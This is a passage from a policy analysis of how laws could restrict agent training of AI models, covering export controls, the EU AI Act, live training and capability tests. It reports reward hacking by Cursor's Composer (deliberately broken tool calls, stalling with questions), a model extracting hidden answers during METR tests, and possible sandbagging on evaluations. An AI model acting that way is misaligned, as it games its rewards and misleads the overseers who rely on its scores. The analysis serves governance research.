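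A developer avoids these difficulties if it moves the whole stage instead of dividing it between sites, although it still has to trust the foreign data centre with its weights. US export law doesn't add much of an obstacle. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### Rules about where training happens

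A rule that covers only training in the country is easy to avoid and can be hard to enforce even against a company that hasn't tried to avoid it. In a British copyright case, for example, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, over using Getty's photographs in training. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the training and development had taken place in the United Kingdom, and it abandoned its claim about training. That also ended a related claim about database rights.

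The court therefore never decided whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later had wording added to the court's order to make this clear.

In its remaining copyright claim, Getty argued that Stability had imported or distributed the finished model, an article that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy" (Popple and Acton, 2026). British law applies a hypothetical test to imported articles. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's argument that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the United Kingdom.

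The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025 because the weights had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* concludes that developers can use a foreign-trained model in Britain without infringing copyright if the model doesn't store or reproduce protected works.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) places the Court of Appeal hearing in the week of 9 November 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled yet. Even if Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", the court would still have to decide whether making the model in Britain would have been an infringement, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI*.

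A tool-only rule could use the same hypothetical test without requiring the model to contain a copy of anything. For example, it could bar a company from selling a model as a tool if training the model in the country would have broken the rule. The authority would then not need to establish where the training happened.

If a legislature uses the place of training, it has to define that place. If it defined it as the place where the weights change, a developer could generate the rollouts at home and move only the updates abroad. In the earlier example with 100 samples, 77 percent of the computation would stay at home. A better definition would count every place where someone generates rollouts, scores them or updates the weights.

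### Chips and headquarters

To keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls, requires a licence to ship them to China. But BIS said in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that export controls therefore didn't stop data centres from giving Chinese customers remote access to these chips.

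The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without the required licences. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023 and attributes confusion about it to the US government's partial retreat from a later rule.

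Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a new rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to certain customers. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

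Some of the wording would be useful in a tool-only rule:

- It applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a company, which should cover an intermediary like Speedmatrix.
- It counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its work among them.
- It covers later changes in use, so chips bought for a permitted customer can need a licence if the data centre starts serving a Chinese one.

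The rule is much less useful for finding agent training because it doesn't distinguish between training methods or stages. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the aim as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. But the licence requirement depends on the amount of computing power, regardless of how the customer uses it. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

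The threshold is also too high. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, while DeepSWE used 64. The fictional developer could do all twelve runs from the earlier example on 760 chips in about 16 days at top speed, or about six weeks at a more realistic 40 percent. The threshold may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

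A chip rule also depends on foreign data centres and governments. Malaysia has advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The United States can apply a lot of pressure. It now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the chips are for a US-headquartered company and the exporter files the required reports. BIS also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. A country that doesn't control the supply of chips couldn't copy this approach.

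The Chinese cases show that companies will use computing power in another country when a rule at home or abroad makes that worthwhile, but not that developers move agent training to avoid AI rules. The companies were responding to limits on hardware, and renting chips abroad was generally lawful under BIS's earlier opinions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". No tool-only rule appears to be in force yet, so nobody could have moved agent training to escape one.

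### The European Union's market rule

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trains the model. If the fictional developer pretrained its model in Canada, gave it agent training in Malaysia and sold it in France, its technical documentation would have to cover both stages, unless the exemption for open models applied.

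If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, but another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. This prevents the developer's licence terms from leaving the model with no responsible provider, but the new provider may know very little about the training. The original developer might have no reason to help, since it never agreed to serve the European market.

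The exception contrasts oddly with the one-third test. A company that gives the fictional model 1e23 FLOP of agent training normally doesn't become its provider. But if the original developer has excluded the EU, a company that sells a system built on the model in the EU becomes the provider even if it has done no training. The second result is better for a tool-only rule because the seller would have to obtain the training records or do without the certificate.

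These details come from guidelines. The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act itself also leaves a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore train an agent in Europe and use it in its own research before the provider duties applied. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents escaping human control, which could happen before an agent reaches the market.

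### Agreements between states

A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states apply the rules to people and companies within their jurisdiction. A developer might still be able to run a forbidden stage in a state that hasn't joined.

Scher and colleagues argue that this is why a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. They expect these two countries to bring in nearly all the others by offering access to AI infrastructure and using sanctions as pressure. Export controls would limit chip supplies to countries that stayed out, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

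Those estimates concern the most advanced models. Agent training would take far less time to move, because a developer could start from public weights and use a few dozen chips already in the country. Controls designed for projects with thousands of chips would probably miss a project that small.

The parties could partly compensate by refusing to certify models from non-party states unless the seller declared each model's whole lineage. This would give foreign developers a commercial reason to keep records, but it wouldn't affect those with no interest in selling to the parties' citizens.

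### A rule that applies across borders

The market rule covers imported models, while a rule based on the developer's home covers models that it never sells in the country. A legislature could combine them:

"No one may offer a model in this country as a tool if anyone, in any country, has given it agent training. A developer based in this country, or whose ultimate parent is based here, must declare all agent training, wherever it takes place, even for models the developer does not sell."

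For each stage, the declaration would name the country, the data centre and the companies that ran the training. US licensing provides a partial precedent. A January 2026 BIS rule requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight countries and territories, including China.

Inspectors normally have no power to enter a data centre in another country, but certification gives the authority a different way to obtain evidence. Getty had to prove where Stability trained its model, although Stability probably held much of the evidence. The authority could instead require a developer that wants a certificate to prove its own account by supplying logs, hosting contracts and fingerprints of the weights before and after each stage, and could refuse the certificate if those records were missing.

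This would sometimes be unfair to honest developers. Companies train abroad because chips are available there or electricity is cheap, and the host country might forbid some records from leaving. The authority could then ask a regulator in that country to inspect the records, much as drug regulators in Europe and the United States rely on each other's factory inspections. At first, though, few countries are likely to have a regulator with the similar rules and technical staff this would require.

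## When does learning during use count as training?

A declaration that lists a country, a data centre and a company for every training stage works only if training happens in separate stages, but some AI systems keep learning while people use them. In live training, the developer regularly updates the weights using data from customers' use of the product. In task-time training, software changes the weights while the model works on a single problem. With stored lessons, the weights stay fixed, but the system saves advice from past attempts as text and gives it to the model on later attempts.

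A developer could use any of these methods to make a certified tool better at taking actions. Existing texts cover live training fairly well but barely address stored lessons.

### Live training

The autocomplete model in Cursor's code editor, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns programmers' reactions into rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

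$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25 percent. The method needs data from the current weights, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The version released in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones.

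Cursor later applied the idea to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests and deploys the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and response times fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error.

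Composer reads files and runs commands during these sessions, so this is agentic reinforcement learning on real work. The training also taught it two unintended ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor at first discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems.

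When a developer trains a model on live use, a change of scaffold can also turn that training into agent training. Suppose the fictional developer updates its certified chatbot every day from users' ratings of single answers, which the wider wording allows. It then adds a web browser to the product, which isn't training and doesn't change the training code. But the next day's ratings cover sessions in which the model searched, read the results and searched again, so the daily update has become agentic reinforcement learning. A rule should require the developer to file a new declaration before it adds tools to any product whose sessions it uses for training.

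### Task-time training

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the problem they wanted it to solve. They gave gpt-oss-120b a problem with a numerical score, such as making a piece of code run faster. In each round, the model wrote 512 solutions, software scored them, and reinforcement learning updated a rank-32 adapter. Each later round started from some of the best solutions so far. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, they kept the best solution. Each problem cost about $500 on Tinker, a hosted training service.

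Their training objective favours one excellent attempt over a good average. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model, an attempt with reward $R$ has the advantage

$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta R})} - 1$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3 and $\beta$ is 2, their advantages are about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. GRPO would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The new objective therefore makes the middling attempt less likely, whereas GRPO would leave it alone.

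The method set records at the time on almost every problem it was tested on. For one programming task on Nvidia's A100 chip, the best human solution took 4,531 microseconds and the model's took 2,198. In a past programming contest, the model only slightly beat the best human, with 567,062 points against 566,997.

It's unclear whether this training is agentic. Each attempt is a single turn, but it can start from an earlier solution that software has already scored, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues observe that reusing solutions effectively adds steps. A drafter who wants to cover the method should count a chain of linked attempts as one attempt. There is less reason to worry about the resulting model, because the training aims only to solve one problem and the developer can delete the adapter afterward. A developer that keeps the adapter and uses it for other customers has trained a model in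 the ordinary sense.

Other methods make lasting changes to the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own training material by listing some implications of a passage, and software then fine-tunes the model on that list. The researchers had first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for material that led to better answers. The updated model correctly answered 47.0 percent of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5 percent after fine-tuning on the passages themselves.

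They also let a 1-billion-parameter model choose the settings for its own updates on visual puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of the updates led to a correct answer, up from 20 percent. However, the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a well-chosen update could solve them. The timing matters to a drafter because the rewards came earlier, while the update during use is ordinary imitation of text that the model wrote itself.

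Software can even change a model's weights during use without training anything at that point. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a second network that takes a user's query and predicts an adapter for it. All the learning happened earlier, when the researchers trained the second network, so a developer using this method could truthfully declare that it does no training during use.

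### Stored lessons

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, describes a way to imitate GRPO without changing the model's weights. The model makes five attempts at each problem, and a program scores them. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the model summarizes each one, works out why the successful ones did better and writes a short lesson. It adds the lesson to a list, or uses it to edit or delete an older one. The model reads the list before every later attempt.

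The team applied this to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a Python tool, using 100 mathematics problems and three rounds of learning, for about $18. The model's score rose from 80.0 to 82.7 percent on AIME 2024 and from 67.9 to 73.3 percent on AIME 2025. Lessons from a separate set of web tasks raised its score on a web research test from 63.2 to 67.8. When the model wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems, its mathematics scores fell slightly, so the gain came from the experience of attempting them.

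The team also points out that this cheap method beat smaller models whose reinforcement learning had cost $10,000 or more, but most of that lead comes from starting with a much stronger model. In one of those projects, reinforcement learning raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 29.6 to 67.0 percent on AIME 2024, while stored lessons raised another model of that size only from 29.1 to 33.5. With stored lessons, a third model of that size fell from 27.5 to 25.5 percent on first attempts at web research. Stored lessons are therefore currently a weak substitute for training, although they may still matter for a model that is already close to being a good agent.

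Some systems combine these methods. In *SIA* (2026), a supervising agent reviews recent attempts and decides whether to change the scaffold or the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" broadly enough to include new training data, different behaviour during use and a better scaffold. A developer can also train lessons into the weights later, much as Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to act as if it had read a hint. A form with separate boxes for training and memory would need to cover systems that move between the two.

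### What the draft treaty covers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run by changes to the weights, so live training and most task-time training qualify. The predicted adapter is a doubtful case, because nothing optimizes it during use. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that leaves the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. It therefore excludes stored lessons, which reach the model through its prompt.

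Even where the draft applies, the runs may be too small to report. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts Composer 2.5 at 32 billion active parameters per token. If a model of that size learned from 5 billion tokens in every five-hour cycle, each update would take

$$6 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 5\times10^{9} \approx 9.6\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about a tenth of the reporting threshold. If the authority added the updates together, the model would exceed the 1e23 FLOP limit above which post-training is banned in about three weeks. The rule would also have to state whether serving customers counts as generating rollouts, since counting it could raise the total by up to a third. By the same approximation, the $500 experiment with gpt-oss-120b took about 2e19 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the reporting threshold.

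### "Prior to deployment" in European law

Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes cumulative computation as covering activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment". A literal reading would include the work on Composer's first version but exclude every later update. A regulator could argue that each update is made before the next version is deployed, but a provider could answer that the recital refers to the deployment of the model, which happens once.

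The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" probably doesn't exclude learning during use, even though it does if read literally. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals aren't binding on their own, although courts use them to interpret the articles. The article that sets the threshold refers to the computation used to train a model, without a time limit. The European Commission quotes the recital in its guidelines, but its counting rules cover the model's whole life, so training by the provider during use should count. A legislature that borrows the recital's wording should still delete "prior to deployment", because the guidelines that correct it aren't binding either.

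Besides updating documentation, providers have other European duties that clearly continue after release. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral to the whole lifecycle, but its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it wouldn't apply to the fictional model.

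Stored lessons belong more naturally to the system around the model. The Act's definition of an AI system, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". But the strictest duties for systems depend on what people use them for. In CERRE's example, a company that moves a system into a high-risk area would take on new obligations. A chatbot that gradually learns to operate an office computer might never trigger those duties.

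| Practice | Draft treaty | Recital 111, read literally | European Commission's guidelines | Wider wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live training | Covered, but each update may be too small to report | Only before first deployment | Covered when the provider does it | Covered if the sessions involve several turns with tools |
| Task-time training | Mostly covered, but usually too small to report | Not covered after deployment | Covered for the provider; other companies face the one-third test | Depends on whether linked attempts count as one |
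| Stored lessons | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear, because it applies to "training" |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap more generally. The computation thresholds it reviews attach no duties to how a finished model is used, even though more of a model's ability now comes from its use.

### Three places to draw the line

The easiest rule to check would count any change to the weights as training, because a fingerprint reveals such a change. The rule would cover the predicted adapter if the authority fingerprinted everything the system loads. But it would treat updates that improve Tab's autocomplete suggestions like agent training, and it would miss stored lessons completely. It would also give developers a reason to switch from training to stored lessons, though that incentive is limited for now because they would lose a lot of performance.

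Defining training as reward-driven change would leave different gaps. The definition would still cover Tab, which is clearly not a general agent, but it would miss the self-adapting model's updates during use, because those are imitation. It could cover stored lessons if the legislature didn't limit it to changes in weights. But the Youtu-Agent team also tried its method without giving the model correct answers or scores. The model compared its own attempts and still improved slightly, to 80.7 and 68.9 percent on the two mathematics tests.

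Direct measurement, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider for modified models, would in principle cover all three practices, but each change is small. On a test of 500 tasks with a success rate near 50 percent, chance can move a score by about 4 points in either direction, so an authority would learn almost nothing from comparing one five-hour update with the next.

A better line would combine the content of the attempts with how long their effects last:

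Learning from use means any process that changes how a model, or a model derived from it, acts in later tasks by using records of the original model's attempts. It includes changing weights and storing material for the model to read.

The developer would have to declare the training when the attempts involve several turns with feedback from software, as the wider wording requires. The rule could exempt changes that the developer deletes at the end of a task and within a set time, since some tasks may last for weeks. It could also exempt a user's own facts and preferences, since a tax chatbot shouldn't need a new certificate to remember that someone is self-employed.

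Lessons shared between users are harder to classify. Suppose an AI office assistant saves the steps that worked when it filed one company's invoices, then reuses them for all 10,000 employees. This is useful personalisation, but it also makes the assistant a better agent. A legislature could exempt lessons used only in one person's sessions and require a declaration for the rest. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but a company can apply it without guessing at anyone's purpose.

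### What each safeguard would cost

Freezing the weights gives the authority the most certainty. The developer of the fictional tool could tolerate this, because it could still release an occasional certified update. For a product like Tab, freezing would end the process that removed so many bad suggestions. It could also delay urgent repairs. If a chatbot began to recommend dangerous doses of a medicine, the developer should be able to correct it immediately and file afterward. A model with frozen weights can also still learn through stored lessons, so the certificate would have to cover shared lessons as well. Inspectors can read those lessons directly, unlike weights.

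Filing a new declaration for every update isn't practical. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and updating 200 of these every five hours would produce about 350,000 versions a year. The developer could instead file one standing declaration for the whole process, listing whose sessions it uses, what earns a reward, which tools the model has and how many turns a session can contain. It would file again before changing any of these, and each month it would submit the fingerprints and the total computation. This resembles a change plan that the authority approves in advance, and it would be little work for an organized company.

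But a standing declaration describes the process without predicting its result. Cursor's engineers could have described Composer's reward accurately and still not have known that the model would learn to make broken tool calls. The authority therefore also needs to test what the system can do. Cursor already tests each version before release, so adding a few agent tasks would take fairly little extra work. Each month, the authority could test a random version against the one it certified, with all shared lessons loaded, because testing a new installation with an empty memory would miss whatever the system had learned.

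For a certified tool, the most reasonable rule is probably to allow live training on single answers under a standing declaration, and to forbid it on sessions with tools unless the authority has approved them. Developers would lose some useful training data, because tool sessions show where a product fails, but they could still use those sessions to find bugs and fix the surrounding software.

All of this relies on the developer's own logs. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI during use and found that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. He considers them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Closer monitoring would also expose more of what customers type, so the authority should ask for session statistics first and read conversations only when it has a specific reason.

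## Should the trigger be the training method or the model's abilities?

Most of the remedies so far widen the definition of agent training to cover more methods, more companies and more of a model's life. A legislature could instead change the trigger, the fact that makes a declaration compulsory or disqualifies a model as a tool. Besides the training method, the trigger could be the amount of computation, the model's measured abilities, or the size or nature of the developer.

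### Naming the method

The fictional rule forbids a named method. Cohen and colleagues defend a similar approach because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger in time. A developer knows its training method before training starts, so an authority can refuse permission before the model exists.

The drawback is that a developer can call the method something else. A list of approved methods, like the one inspectors might use under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, reverses the burden. For a tool-only rule, it might read:

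- Prediction of general text, without records selected to teach a model to act.
- Imitation of single answers to written questions.
- Preference optimization on single answers.
- Reinforcement learning on written problems, with one turn per attempt and no tools.

Developers would need approval before using any method not on the approved list. Similarly, European food law allows manufacturers to use only the additives on its list, under the conditions the list sets. A developer that combined models by solving linear equations could deny that this was training, but it would still need approval because its method wouldn't be on the list.

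Developers would then relabel their training to fit one of the entries. If the third entry said only "preference optimization", Song and colleagues' training on whole agent transcripts would qualify. Each entry therefore needs limits on turns, tools and the source of the data, much like the wider wording proposed earlier.

A list would also be slow to change. Researchers constantly publish new training methods, most of them harmless ways to save money, and officials would have to review each one. Scher and colleagues can accept the delay because their treaty aims to halt progress toward superintelligence and also restricts research on AI algorithms. The delay would do much more harm to a country that wants better tools.

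Even if the list were perfect, approved methods could still produce an agent. Bengio and colleagues worry that models may absorb goals by imitating people, and that concern applies to the first entry on the list, which every developer uses.

### Counting computation

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is the main trigger based on computation now in force. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such triggers. Developers can't train a model without computation, they can estimate the amount in advance, and others can verify it afterward. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

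These are good reasons to use computation to find the most capable models, but agent training uses too little computation for such a threshold to catch. The article also notes that estimates of training computation typically cover only the final pretraining run, so they leave out agent training. It recommends using a threshold to select models for further scrutiny.

Ansari raises a different objection, that developers can substitute computation during use for computation during training. In his example, an ability that would take 1e26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 1e24 FLOP in a system that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. He would still keep the thresholds as a first screen.

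### Designating models by ability

The AI Act also has a trigger based on a model's abilities. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 1e25 FLOP, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can access and how readily it learns new tasks, as well as its size, training computation and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation.

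This power would be difficult to use against the fictional model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and designation requires equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with 3e24 FLOP could be a competent office agent and still be far from the frontier. The standard also rises as the frontier advances, so a model that doesn't qualify this year is even less likely to qualify next year. A tool-only rule would need a fixed level of agent ability.

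A fixed level can cause disputes too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when AI capabilities are advancing, or are expected by the company to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on a published assessment by her colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This threshold concerns a company's research speed rather than one model's skill, but an authority would face similar arguments whenever a result fell near the line.

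Developers often control the evidence for such decisions. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's September 2026 summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment, it ran a few tests of its own but relied primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. An ability trigger can therefore depend on a developer's statements almost as much as a training declaration does, unless the authority has the staff and legal powers to run the tests itself.

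### How METR measures agent ability

METR publishes the best-known measure of agent ability, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives each task to the AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

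$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log_2 h - \log_2 t]\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The agent should succeed on 88 percent of one-hour tasks and 12 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 92 minutes.

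Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for four hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all four-hour office tasks, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly technical, and a program can score them.

Progress on this measure has been fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to a summary of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about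 a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The estimates for the best models are imprecise because the test has few long tasks. According to METR's January 2026 announcement, the version introduced that month had 31 long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates.

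A tool-only rule would probably set its limit much lower, perhaps at an hour or less, where there are more tasks. But limits in part of this range would be unreliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal limit of an hour or two would therefore be safer than one of 10 minutes, which a model could cross because of a trivial improvement or a slightly different set of tasks.

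### Tools, effort and cheating

An authority that tests a model has to choose its scaffold, and this choice can decide the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in a neutral scaffold that all developers' models can use, and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the higher score. The neutral score may be fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to a safety limit.

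Effort also makes a difference. If an agent succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts and software can recognize a success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Attempts are rarely this independent. METR found that, on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly help with the mixed third. Letting an agent generate more text can also help, and METR checks whether each model was allowed enough. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, in which case their scores would understate their abilities.

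Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The disagreement wouldn't matter for a tool-only rule with a two-hour limit, since all three figures exceed it, but it could determine whether a rule aimed only at the strongest agents applies. Counting every cheating run as a failure would also be odd, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is itself an agent skill.

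A test may fail to find the upper limit of a strong model's abilities. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. In its summary that month, METR wrote that these tasks were not enough to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. This is a particular problem for tool certificates, because an authority can use a few impressive successes to show that a model is an agent, but to certify a model as a tool it has to show that the model can't do certain things. A failed attempt may only mean that the tester used a poor scaffold or gave up too early.

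How far tests understate ability varies. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 and some of the scaffold effects in the earlier comparisons were large, but other models gained little. An authority could reduce the error by letting outside teams compete to get the highest score from a model and using the best result.

### Tests can also overstate ability

Performance on self-contained tasks can exaggerate how useful an agent would be at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolations come to roughly nine and six hours. The ratios are rough because internal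 work differs from METR's tasks in content and scoring.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In one task from METR's November update, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, though the best came close.

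Under a tool-only rule, overstating a model's ability is usually less dangerous than understating it, because it mostly keeps mediocre agents from getting certificates. But a legislature shouldn't assume that a model with a two-hour horizon can replace an employee for two hours, or choose a limit on that basis.

### Regulating the developer

California's SB 53 already places extra duties on developers with high revenue. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further by focusing frontier AI regulation mainly on the developing company instead of the individual model. The rules would apply based on a trigger such as the company's annual spending on AI research and development.

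They argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. How it protects its weights, uses unreleased models internally and supervises its researchers may matter more than the properties of any one model. A threshold for models also goes out of date when training methods change, whereas a company that spends billions on AI will remain easy to identify. Relabeling a training stage, or splitting it into twelve runs, wouldn't change what the company spent.

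A trigger based on company size could miss agents built by small developers. DeepSWE's training was cheap enough that a startup could train another public model the same way without coming near a threshold meant for frontier companies. A company's size also doesn't show whether a particular model is a tool. The trigger can determine who must keep records and admit inspectors, but deciding which models may have certificates requires another test.

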